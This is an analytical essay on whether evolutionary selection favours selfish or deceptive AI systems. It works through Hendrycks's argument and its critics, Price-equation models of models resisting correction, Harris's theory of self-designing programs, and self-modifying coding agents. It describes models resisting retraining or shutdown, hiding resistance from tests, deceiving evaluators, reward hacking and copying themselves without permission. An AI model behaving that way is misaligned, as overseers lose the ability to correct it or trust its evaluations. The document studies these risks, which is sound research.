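Businesses might become evolutionary individuals sooner. They vary and compete, but they don't normally leave offspring. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that this could change if a firm's routines, knowledge and decision procedures came to reside in a portable AI system. Someone could then copy the system into a new company, which would recruit its own staff and resemble its parent. A generation would last as long as it takes to set up a company, and the market would favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most reliably. On Rainey's account, employees would keep their jobs to the extent that they complied with the system's routines. He draws a parallel with mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and have since lost their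 independence and most of their genes.

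## Does selection among AI systems favour selfish ones?

Some AI systems leave more descendants than others, whichever unit a modeller counts. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may come to dominate AI development whatever developers intend. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

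Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The information could be code, weights or a way of behaving. The term doesn't imply a motive, so it covers a system that puts people out of work even if that system has no concept of a person. He also counts a system as selfish if it helps other AI systems but not people, because similar systems carry much of the same information.

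### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's three conditions. He expects variation because firms, armies and private users want different things and will adapt systems accordingly. He calls heredity "retention", and requires only that each version resemble the one before it. Fine-tuning an old model meets this condition, and so does training a new one from scratch with the same data and methods. Systems also spread at different rates. People adopt useful ones, but also ones that merely look useful, since trainers can reward only what they believe to be right. A firm is also less likely to switch off a system that its daily work depends on.

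Given these differences, competition is supposed to favour selfish systems. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the law-abiding agent's options and more, so it should earn at least as much if it judges the risks well. Human checks also cost money, and a firm that has seen no errors for a year will be tempted to drop them. Hendrycks expects firms that resist these temptations to lose business to firms that don't.

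His evidence comes from the history of AI. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but even developers don't fully understand how today's neural networks work. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that their programs became selfish.

Evolution has also produced altruism, so Hendrycks has to explain why AI systems would not evolve to be kind to people. One source of altruism is kinship. A gene for helping relatives spreads when

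rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Two copies of the same weights have an r of 1, so helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Between a person and an AI system r is roughly 0, so no benefit is large enough.

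Another source is reciprocity, the exchange of favours, but it lasts only while people have something to offer. Hendrycks expects that to end once AI systems are far more capable than we are. For the same reason, he expects groups of only AI systems to outcompete groups that include people. He also doubts that intelligent systems would automatically become moral, or that their morality would necessarily protect people.

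### What Lewontin's conditions leave open

The conditions for natural selection establish that some traits will spread at the expense of others, but not which ones. Hendrycks overlooks this second question when he concludes that, because the conditions guarantee natural selection, the only open question is how intense it will be. His appendix lists ten kinds of things that meet the conditions, including legal systems. He writes that legal systems tend to survive if they are fair and efficient, so intense selection among them would produce more fairness.

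The argument also depends on how selfishness is defined. If a trait is selfish whenever it spreads its bearer's information, then selection favours selfishness almost by definition, and even a spaniel's floppy ears are selfish if breeders prefer them. The worrying conclusion requires the narrower definition in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, where selfish traits are those that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. Whether selection favours those traits is an empirical question.

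The Price equation shows which facts matter. Take resistance to correction, where a model works around attempts to retrain it or shut it down. Suppose that 50 of 100 models are useful and 20 of the 100 resist correction. Developers select only for usefulness, so useful models leave an average of 1.2 descendants each and the others leave 1.0, whether or not they resist. Descendants are perfect copies. Let z be 1 for a model that resists and 0 for one that doesn't. Average fitness f̄ is 1.1 and average z is 0.2, so their product is 0.22.

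| | Resisters are mostly useful | Resisters are mostly less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Useful models that resist | 16 | 4 |
| Less useful models that resist | 4 | 16 |
| Useful models that don't resist | 34 | 46 |
| Less useful models that don't resist | 46 | 34 |
| Average of fitness times z | 0.232 | 0.208 |
| Covariance of fitness and z | +0.012 | −0.012 |
| Change in resisters' share (covariance/1.1) | +1.1 points | −1.1 points |
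| Resisters' share after one generation | 21.1% | 18.9% |
| Resisters' share in the long run | 32% | 8% |

Resistance spreads in one case and declines in the other, though developers apply the same rule in both and never select for or against resistance. Even in the left-hand column, resistance does not take over. Once only useful models remain, all are equally fit, and the share of resisters stays at 16 out of 50, as it was among the original useful models. Resistance would spread further only if resisters kept producing new useful variants more often than other models did, for instance because the same abilities make a model both useful and resistant. Hendrycks's appendix includes a requirement for this kind of causal link, which he takes from Godfrey-Smith.

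Resistance could also affect survival directly. Let u be 1 for a useful model and 0 for a less useful one, and let s be the number of extra descendants a model leaves because it resists, with usefulness held equal. Fitness is then f = 1 + 0.2u + sz, and

Cov(f, z) = 0.2 Cov(u, z) + s Var(z)

Hendrycks expects s to be positive because systems that are hard to switch off stay in use. If developers discard models they catch resisting, s is negative. In the example, Var(z) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so resistance would spread even in the right-hand column if s were above 0.075, and would decline even in the left-hand column if s were below −0.075.

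Retraining works through the transmission term instead. In the left-hand column, with s at zero, removing resistance from slightly more than 5 percent of the resisters' descendants would be enough to keep the share of resisters from rising in that generation.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks shows that AI systems undergo natural selection in this broad sense, which includes a breeder's choices, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. Hendrycks deliberately sets the distinction aside because he thinks developers under competitive pressure have little real choice, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich think the distinction is crucial for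 predicting whether AI systems will be selfish.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree, and places populations in a space with several dimensions, such as how faithfully their members copy themselves and how far success depends on the members' own features rather than on luck. A population that scores highly on all of them is a paradigm case. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they copy themselves but don't mutate. Empires are also marginal because they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with the paradigm case on several dimensions.

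| Dimension | Paradigm case of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | At least partly the choices of designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large leaps or whole replacements |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals and from older systems that are not parents |
| Selection | Blind | By people who can foresee some of the results |

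They consider the last row the most important. Even if all variation were random, intelligent selectors could direct the outcome towards what they wanted.

Domestication is evolution in which breeders plan which animals reproduce, and a population goes feral when it escapes their control. Wild animals that look after themselves generally leave more offspring. Dogs that bite people often leave none, because their owners kill them or keep them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek as a result. Boudry and Friederich compare current AI systems to dogs rather than wild animals. OpenAI decided to build and release both GPT-4 and GPT-5; the first did not compete in the wild and give birth to the second. If developers also weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, these traits lower fitness.

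Domesticated AI systems could still be very dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Those systems would be domesticated because their makers controlled their reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich also don't think that market competition makes selection blind. Aviation grew safer while airlines competed, because passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards and accidents ruin reputations. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

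Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from these industries in two ways. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list all its possible failures in advance, and its makers understand much less about how it works. They answer that a wide range of uses also exposes AI to many selection pressures from people with some foresight, and that farmers bred crops successfully for millennia without knowing about DNA.

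Boudry and Friederich concede a conditional version of Hendrycks's claim. They would expect AI systems to evolve a drive for dominance and to resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed over many generations for computing power and money. They add that selection would not necessarily be blind even if AI systems escaped human control, because intelligent systems might plan their own evolution.

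### Can the breeders see what they are breeding?

Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one use out of 10,000. A tester who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the fault, but ten million uses after release would produce it about 1,000 times. Farmers had this problem too, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous.

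Unlike a potato, an AI system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well until its release. Hendrycks compares deceptive AI systems to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so the argument risks assuming what it sets out to prove. This is a fair objection to using deception to explain how selfishness begins. But the Price equation applies regardless of where the first resisters came from, and a flaw in training could produce them. Boudry and Friederich themselves cite reports of deceptive behaviour that programmers did not intend.

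Hidden resistance still needs some advantage to spread. Suppose that 18 of the 20 resisters in the example resist openly and two hide it, and that developers catch and discard all 18. Two of the remaining 82 models still resist, so testing has cut the share of resisters from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, although the tests can't detect those that remain. The other 80 models also passed, so the hidden resisters will gain on them only if they are more useful on average or if their resistance helps them later.

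In a release on work by Müller and colleagues, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares imperfect control of AI reproduction to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. The analogy fits behavioural tests badly, because harmless models pass them, whereas antibiotics kill harmless bacteria too. It fits limits on copying better. Suppose developers allow each of 100 models one copy per generation, but one lineage escapes the limit and grows by 20 percent per generation. After 20 generations it has about 38 members, or 28 percent of the population, and after 40 it makes up 94 percent. The Centre concludes that human control over reproduction must be absolute. In this example, however, deleting more than one in six of the runaway copies each generation would be enough to shrink the lineage, although developers would have to find them.

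### Is usefulness linked to loss of control?

According to the release, farmers selected for traits, such as milk yield or wool, that do not help an animal evade its keeper, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Müller and his co-authors therefore expect a positive covariance between usefulness and resistance, as in the left-hand column of the table, where useful models are more likely to resist. This also weakens Boudry and Friederich's argument that many uses bring many different selection pressures, since almost every use rewards greater ability.

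But a model that can evade correction won't necessarily do so. A more capable model might be better at evading correction and also at understanding and following instructions. Developers could train it to accept correction, and customers may find a model less useful simply because it ignores instructions. Müller and his co-authors give a plausible reason for a positive covariance, but neither their reply nor the release reports a measurement of it.

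### Users as breeders

In an AI market, many people share the breeder's role, rather than one person with a plan. Developers decide what to release, firms decide what to buy, users decide what to keep, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Darwin described something similar when he distinguished methodical breeding from "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich mention this category, and also note that biologists often regard house cats as only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

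Their aviation example works because the customers fly on the planes and want them to be safe. Users of an AI assistant may instead prefer one that flatters them, and an AI system may harm people who never chose it. Hendrycks warned that training by human approval could produce models that tell people what they want to hear. He also predicted that people would grow attached to charming systems and object to deleting them.

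The protests over GPT-4o partly bear him out. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, some because they had come to regard GPT-4o as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The firm retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment had kept the model in use for about six more months, so traits that please users can affect how long a model survives. But OpenAI made both decisions, as a breeder would, and a model that stays in use longer does not necessarily leave more descendants. The episode would count as selection in the fuller sense if developers trained later models to inspire the same attachment. It is weak evidence about resistance to correction, because the resistance came from users rather than from GPT-4o itself.

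### Evolvable AI

Müller, a biologist who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote *Evolvable AI* with the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, which have appeared even in very simple digital systems.

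They argue that the danger does not depend on superhuman intelligence. The HUN-REN release gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. Also according to the release, AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so a population of AI systems that copied itself efficiently would eventually take what people need. Evolving AI systems could also improve faster than a virus. According to Stuff, Müller and his co-authors suggest that a language model could work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, and then find and add the code.

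Their distinction is close to the one between domestication and going feral, as Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He too thinks discussions of AI risk neglect natural selection. Most writers rely instead on instrumental convergence, the idea that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal, and he finds its assumptions more open to dispute. But he argues that his opponents overstate how close AI is to evolving beyond human control.

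In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto machines without permission. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not result from evolution, but say it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive would apply even if Boudry were right about how far off the danger is.

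### Which findings would favour each side?

For systems that people still breed, measuring the covariance itself would be most informative. Researchers could test many models of about the same age for usefulness and resistance to correction, then count each model's descendants. Comparing old models with new ones would mislead, since both traits might have changed over time for unrelated reasons. If the more useful models resisted more, and resistant models left more descendants than equally useful ones that didn't resist, both terms of the covariance formula would be positive. That would supply the premise missing from Hendrycks's argument. If developers withdrew resistant models as soon as they found them, and customers avoided those models, Boudry and Friederich would be right about the direction of selection.

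A correlation would not be enough, as the 32 percent ceiling in the example shows. Researchers would also need to train resistance out of some models and check whether usefulness fell. Müller and colleagues should expect a fall, because they predict a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. If usefulness stayed the same, developers could remove the trait without losing customers, and competition would give them little reason to keep it. The researchers would also have to check, for example by examining the models' internal workings as well as their answers, that the training had not merely taught the models to hide their resistance.

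Most of these studies need better records of descent. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools and merged models as well as weights. They also propose that assessors check five things about each system: whether it can start copies of itself, whether changes persist in the copies, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what outside resources the system can reach. Their list of selection pressures includes user engagement and market performance, so it covers the slow influence of users as well as escapes.

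The same five checks would help to show whether AI systems had gone feral. A system that copies itself onto another server can reproduce. Researchers would need further evidence that such systems had begun to evolve on their own: unsupervised copies with heritable differences that affect how many further copies they leave. Selection for resistance would then no longer depend on what developers or customers wanted, and Boudry and Friederich agree that the result could be very dangerous.

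## What changes when AI systems design their own successors?

In most of the examples so far, developers or chance determined how a descendant would differ from its parent. Some coding agents already rewrite their own code to produce new versions, and Harris built his 2026 theory for populations of such systems. He starts from the selection-mutation model, with fitnesses f and a table Q of copying errors. When programs design their successors, Q looks very different, and average fitness may fall even though selection continues.

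### The fittest type can lose even in biology

Harris gives a formula for the survival of the flattest, where a less fit type wins because its mutants do nearly as well. Suppose organisms vary in d traits, offspring differ from their parents by a random amount of typical size σ in each trait, and fitness falls off around a peak of height f_max in a bell curve of width s. In the long run, the population around the peak multiplies each generation by

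λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s²

The part in square brackets is the penalty for offspring that land away from the peak. With two traits, the exponent d/2 is 1. A peak of height 2 that is as wide as a typical mutation has ν = 1 and a penalty factor of 0.38, so λ is 0.76 and the population shrinks. A peak of height 1.2 that is ten times as wide as a typical mutation has ν = 0.01 and a penalty factor of 0.90, so λ is 1.09 and the population grows. The penalty is more severe with more traits.

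### A tree of programs

The formula assumes that mutation has no preferred direction, so later mutations can roughly undo earlier ones and the population can settle into a steady mix of types. Systems that design their successors instead choose the direction of change. There are also too many possible designs to list. The number of different programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of them would crash or do nothing.

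Harris therefore replaces the finite list of types with an infinite tree. The root is the first program, each branch leads to a successor its parent might design, and no path returns to an earlier program. Each generation contains only new programs, so the population can never reach a steady mix of programs.

People still set f by allocating computing power among the programs. They could base the allocation on how well the programs perform assigned tasks, or on their impressions from talking to the programs. The programs determine Q because they design the successors. People can refuse to run a successor, but they do not choose which one a program designs.

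Fitness does not have to rise in this model. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, so that the tree is a single line, which Harris calls a ray. Fitness along it could fall from 1.2 to 1.0 to 0.8 and so on towards zero. Each generation contains only one design, so selection has no effect, and the transmission term of the Price equation accounts for the whole change. An intelligent system might design a worse successor because, as Harris points out, a temporary drop in fitness could be a necessary step towards later success.

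### Lineage exponents

To predict which programs win, one has to look beyond their own fitness to that of their descendants. Let Zₙ(s) be the size of program n's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. In each generation the lineage multiplies by the average fitness of its current members. The lineage exponent is its growth factor per generation in the long run:

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

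Suppose program A and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2, while program B has a fitness of 0.5 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage has 1.2 units and B's has 0.5. After five generations, B's lineage is slightly ahead, at 2.53 to 2.49, and its size relative to A's keeps growing by 25 percent every generation. The exponents are 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B.

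Harris proves that an exponent can fall from a program to its descendants but never rise, because a program's lineage contains the lineages of all its descendants. If the population consists of two groups with different exponents, the group with the higher one takes over. Equal exponents don't guarantee that both groups survive. A lineage with a constant fitness of 1 and a lineage with fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on both have an exponent of 1, but the second keeps shrinking and its share tends to zero. Some lineages have no exponent. For example, if fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in stretches that lengthen fast enough, the average growth factor never converges, so Harris uses its upper and lower limits instead.

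In his main example, each program has two possible successors with equal probability, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The root has a fitness of 1. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8. If we write 1 for a step up and 0 for a step down, program 10 has a fitness of 1 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 1.25. In general, a program with the digits b₁ to bₜ has fitness

fₙ = 1 + Σⱼ (2bⱼ − 1)2⁻ʲ

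The remaining steps add up to 2⁻ᵗ, so no descendant can be fitter than fₙ + 2⁻ᵗ. The lineage exponent equals this ceiling. It can't be higher, because no generation can multiply by more than the ceiling. For the lower bound, consider only the descendants whose first m steps all go up. They are a fixed fraction of the possible descendants, and a constant factor doesn't affect the long-run growth rate. Their later fitness stays within 2 × 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺ᵐ⁾ of the ceiling, and m can be as large as we like, so the exponent can't be any lower.

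| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent | Lineage's share, generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 37.5% | 52.5% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| 01 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The lineage of program 10 keeps growing, by nearly 50 percent per generation in the long run, but its share of the population still tends to zero. Within the lineage of program 11, the share of every program with a 0 anywhere in its digits also tends to zero. The average fitness of the population approaches 2, although no program ever reaches it.

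### Conditions under which fitness rises

In the binary tree, half of each program's successors are improvements. Harris looks for weaker conditions that would still keep fitness high. The first, which he calls η-preservation, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least ηf*, where f* is the upper limit on the fitness that evolution can reach. If η = 0.1 and f* = 2, the guaranteed growth factor is only 0.2, so the population could still shrink by 80 percent per generation.

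Average fitness may also fluctuate forever under η-preservation. In one of Harris's examples, each program on a main line has a fitness of 1 and sends a fraction η of its offspring to the next program on the line and the rest to side branches. The side branches start with a fitness of zero in one generation and b in the next. If η and b are both 0.5, average fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625, according to his formulas.

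The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only locked copies of itself. Under this condition, if f* is finite and above zero, average fitness converges to f* and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

The proof compares two growth rates. If f* = 2 and η = 0.1, the threshold can be any number between (1 − η)f* = 1.8 and f* = 2, such as 1.9. The proof divides the population into locked programs with fitness above 1.9 and all other programs.

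1. The other programs, as a group, multiply by at most 1.9 per generation. This is obvious for those with a fitness of 1.9 or less. An unlocked program may have a fitness of up to 2, but at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies. If its fitness is above 1.9, these copies leave the group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the group.
2. Since 2 is the ceiling on reachable fitness, evolution produces some program with a fitness above 1.9, say 1.95. Its locked copies multiply by 1.95 per generation and never produce anything else.
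3. The locked group therefore outgrows the rest and takes over, so average fitness eventually stays above any value below 1.9. The same argument works for a threshold of 1.99 or 1.999, so average fitness converges to 2.

Convergence can be slow. At these growth rates, the locked group could need about 354 generations to grow from 1 to 99 percent of the population. Locking also has a drawback that the theorem doesn't cover. Locked programs design nothing new, so as they take over, the share of programs still searching for better designs tends to zero.

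The theorem fails if fitness has no ceiling. Suppose that for each program in a line of successors, 10 percent of its offspring are locked copies, 10 percent are a much fitter successor and 80 percent have zero fitness. If fitness rises fast enough, the newest program's offspring always outnumber everything earlier programs left behind. About 80 percent of the population then has zero fitness in every generation, while average fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that under locking with unbounded fitness, the average exceeds any given level again and again, but he doesn't know whether it can also keep falling back.

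A limited supply of computers would not provide the missing upper bound on fitness. Each design's share depends only on the ratios between fitnesses, so people could give each new design a thousand times as much computing power per program as the previous one without increasing the total. To keep fitness bounded, they would have to limit how strongly they favour new designs over old ones.

### Fitness and usefulness

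If fitness converges, whether people benefit depends on how useful the fittest programs are. Harris defines μ(f) as the average utility to people of programs with fitness f, and a population's utility as the average over its members. If μ is continuous and bounded, and the conditions of the locking theorem hold, expected utility converges to μ(f*).

This is the utility of the fittest programs, which may not be the highest utility available. For example, if people give most computing power to the assistants they find most engaging, utility might peak at a fitness of 1.5 and then decline. Evolution would still increase the population's fitness beyond 1.5 to f*.

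Rare catastrophic programs can break the link between fitness and utility. If almost every program contributes 1 unit of utility but one in a million subtracts a billion, the average is about −999. In Harris's extreme case, utility is the logarithm of fitness, so a single program with zero fitness makes total utility minus infinity, even if such programs become ever rarer. Their share of the population may still understate the danger. One in a million means one program in a population of a million but a thousand in a population of a billion, so if the population grows fast enough, the number of catastrophic programs can rise while their share tends to zero.

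### Selection for deception

AI systems can deceive the people who evaluate them. Harris models this by splitting fitness into two parts, f = f_C + f_D, where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the evaluators. He assumes that programs pass on the two traits independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under locking and bounded fitness, evolution maximises both traits. If capability can contribute at most 1.0 and deception at most 0.5, average fitness converges to 1.5, and only programs at or near both maxima come close to that value.

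The independence assumption matters because it ensures that every reachable level of capability can occur with every reachable level of deception. If deceptive programs were less likely, but still able, to design capable successors, the result would be the same but take longer, since locked copies preserve the combination once it appears. The result changes if a program can't have both traits in full. Suppose each program divides a fixed effort, putting a fraction e into deception and 1 − e into capability. Total fitness still converges to its maximum, but the value of e at that maximum depends on how fitness increases with each kind of effort.

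| Assumption | f_C in the long run | f_D in the long run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off (Harris) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Trade-off, f_C = 1 − e and f_D = 0.5e | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trade-off, f_C = 1 − e and f_D = 1.5e | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Trade-off with diminishing returns, f_C = √(1 − e) and f_D = 0.5√e | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.12 |

In the last row, programs evolve to spend a fifth of their effort on deception, because a little deception carries only a small fitness penalty. Their capability is 11 percent below what honest programs could achieve. A trade-off therefore removes deception only if even the first small effort to deceive people loses more fitness than it gains.

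Additive fitness is also a strong assumption. If evaluators only pass or fail programs, and treat all that pass alike, an honest program that passes is as fit as a deceptive one that passes. Selection then favours neither, and the mix of honest and deceptive programs depends on which designs programs tend to produce. If evaluators also withdraw computing power from programs they catch deceiving them, deception's contribution to fitness, f_D, can be negative, and selection then favours honest programs unless some form of deception goes undetected.

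### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as scores on well-defined computing tasks, so that deceiving people no longer helps a program leave more descendants. He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, a problem AI researchers call reward hacking.

This concedes a lot, because the theorem holds whatever the second trait is. If f_D is the fitness a program gains by exploiting flaws in a benchmark, evolution maximises that instead. The proposal is still attractive if exploiting tests is less dangerous than manipulating people, and it may well be, since developers can repair a flawed test and rerun it on every program in the archive. But people also choose the tests and read the results. If they discard programs they catch cheating, programs that hide their cheating leave more descendants than programs that cheat openly,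 so selection again favours deceiving people.

### What the theory leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. The programs don't communicate, form coalitions or compete strategically, and they can't adapt their designs to the rest of the population. People and programs don't respond to each other's behaviour. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of an older one. One open mathematical question is how much of the convergence result would still hold if programs preserved themselves less perfectly than locking requires.

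Some of these omissions already matter for working systems that rewrite themselves, although these systems are much smaller than the populations Harris has in mind.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *Goedel Machines* describes a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

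Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent is Python code around a language model with fixed weights, and the first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive. A separate model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement, which the parent implements by editing its own code. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and stays there as a possible parent.

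The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the fraction of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight is 0.05, about the same as for a childless agent that solves only 20 percent. The rule thus spreads reproduction across the archive. It also means that an agent's fitness falls with every working child, whereas in Harris's model each program has a fixed fitness.

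After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the evolved agents could edit single lines instead of whole files and made several attempts at a task before choosing the best. These gains carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 percent on that benchmark, compared with 19.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, with the same model, the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the original.

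Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent designs all the others | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

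The version without an archive, which is close to Harris's single line, barely improved because one bad redesign handicapped every later agent. The version that always picked the best scorer did worse than the full system, which fits the idea that a program's own fitness poorly predicts its lineage's fitness. In the lineage leading to the best SWE-bench agent, scores fell below the parent's twice, in rounds 4 and 56.

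Only 51.3 percent of the new agents in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code. The figure was 32.5 percent when the first agent did all the designing, so the agents had become more reliable designers as they evolved. A broken agent leaves no descendants, so the η in Harris's preservation condition was at most 0.513 in this run. It may have been much lower, because many working agents were worse than their parents.

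### Is an archive the same as locking?

Like locking, the archive prevents a bad redesign from destroying a good agent. Unlike a locked copy, an archived agent can keep designing successors, but it doesn't multiply. Harris's proof relies on the fittest locked copies multiplying faster than everything else, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine selects against agents that already have many children. Its archive preserves the best agent without making it common, so there is no reason to expect the archive's average score to converge to the maximum.

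This hardly matters in a search, because the researchers need only the best agent at the end and the failures stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. If people were using every member of the population, they would also care about the average and the worst members.

The model that proposed improvements in the experiment could see the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could have gamed the benchmark by suggesting code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the records and found no sign of this, and the agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. They warn, however, that if a benchmark omits properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment.

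### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) chooses parents by their descendants' results as well as their own. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), its name refers to Huxley's notion of a clade, or lineage. The system counts the tasks that each agent's clade has solved and failed. It then draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent.

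Suppose agent X solved 6 of 10 tasks but its descendants only 20 of 90, while agent Y solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 60 of 90. The clade totals are 26 and 64 out of 100, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine will nearly always choose Y over X. This is close to selecting by lineage exponent, except that the clade total averages past scores, whereas an exponent describes growth in the distant future. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run value of each clade would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original machine.

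*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents but lets agents learn from other lineages. An agent that has failed a task can study how an agent from another lineage handled it and adapt the useful part to its own code. It can also compare its own attempts at two different tasks. Suppose a task requires four features and one of them is faulty. After one failure, a repair to a randomly chosen feature targets the faulty one a quarter of the time. If the same fault also causes a failure on a task that shares only two of those features, the agent can choose between those two, and the chance rises to a half. The researchers prove for an idealised model that both kinds of comparison make successful repairs more likely.

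On Polyglot, their system raised the score of agents built on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. The starting score was already well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final 30.7 percent, so most of the difference between the two systems' final scores may come from the underlying model. The borrowing matters more for Harris's theory than the score does, because a new agent now draws on two lineages, which the tree doesn't allow. The successors that an agent designs also depend on which other agents exist, so Q is no longer fixed.

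The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change the procedure that decides what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit this procedure, which allowed the researchers to evolve agents for tasks other than coding. Over five runs, the median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. The median score for designing reward functions to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Without an archive, the final medians for these two tasks were 0 and 0.116.

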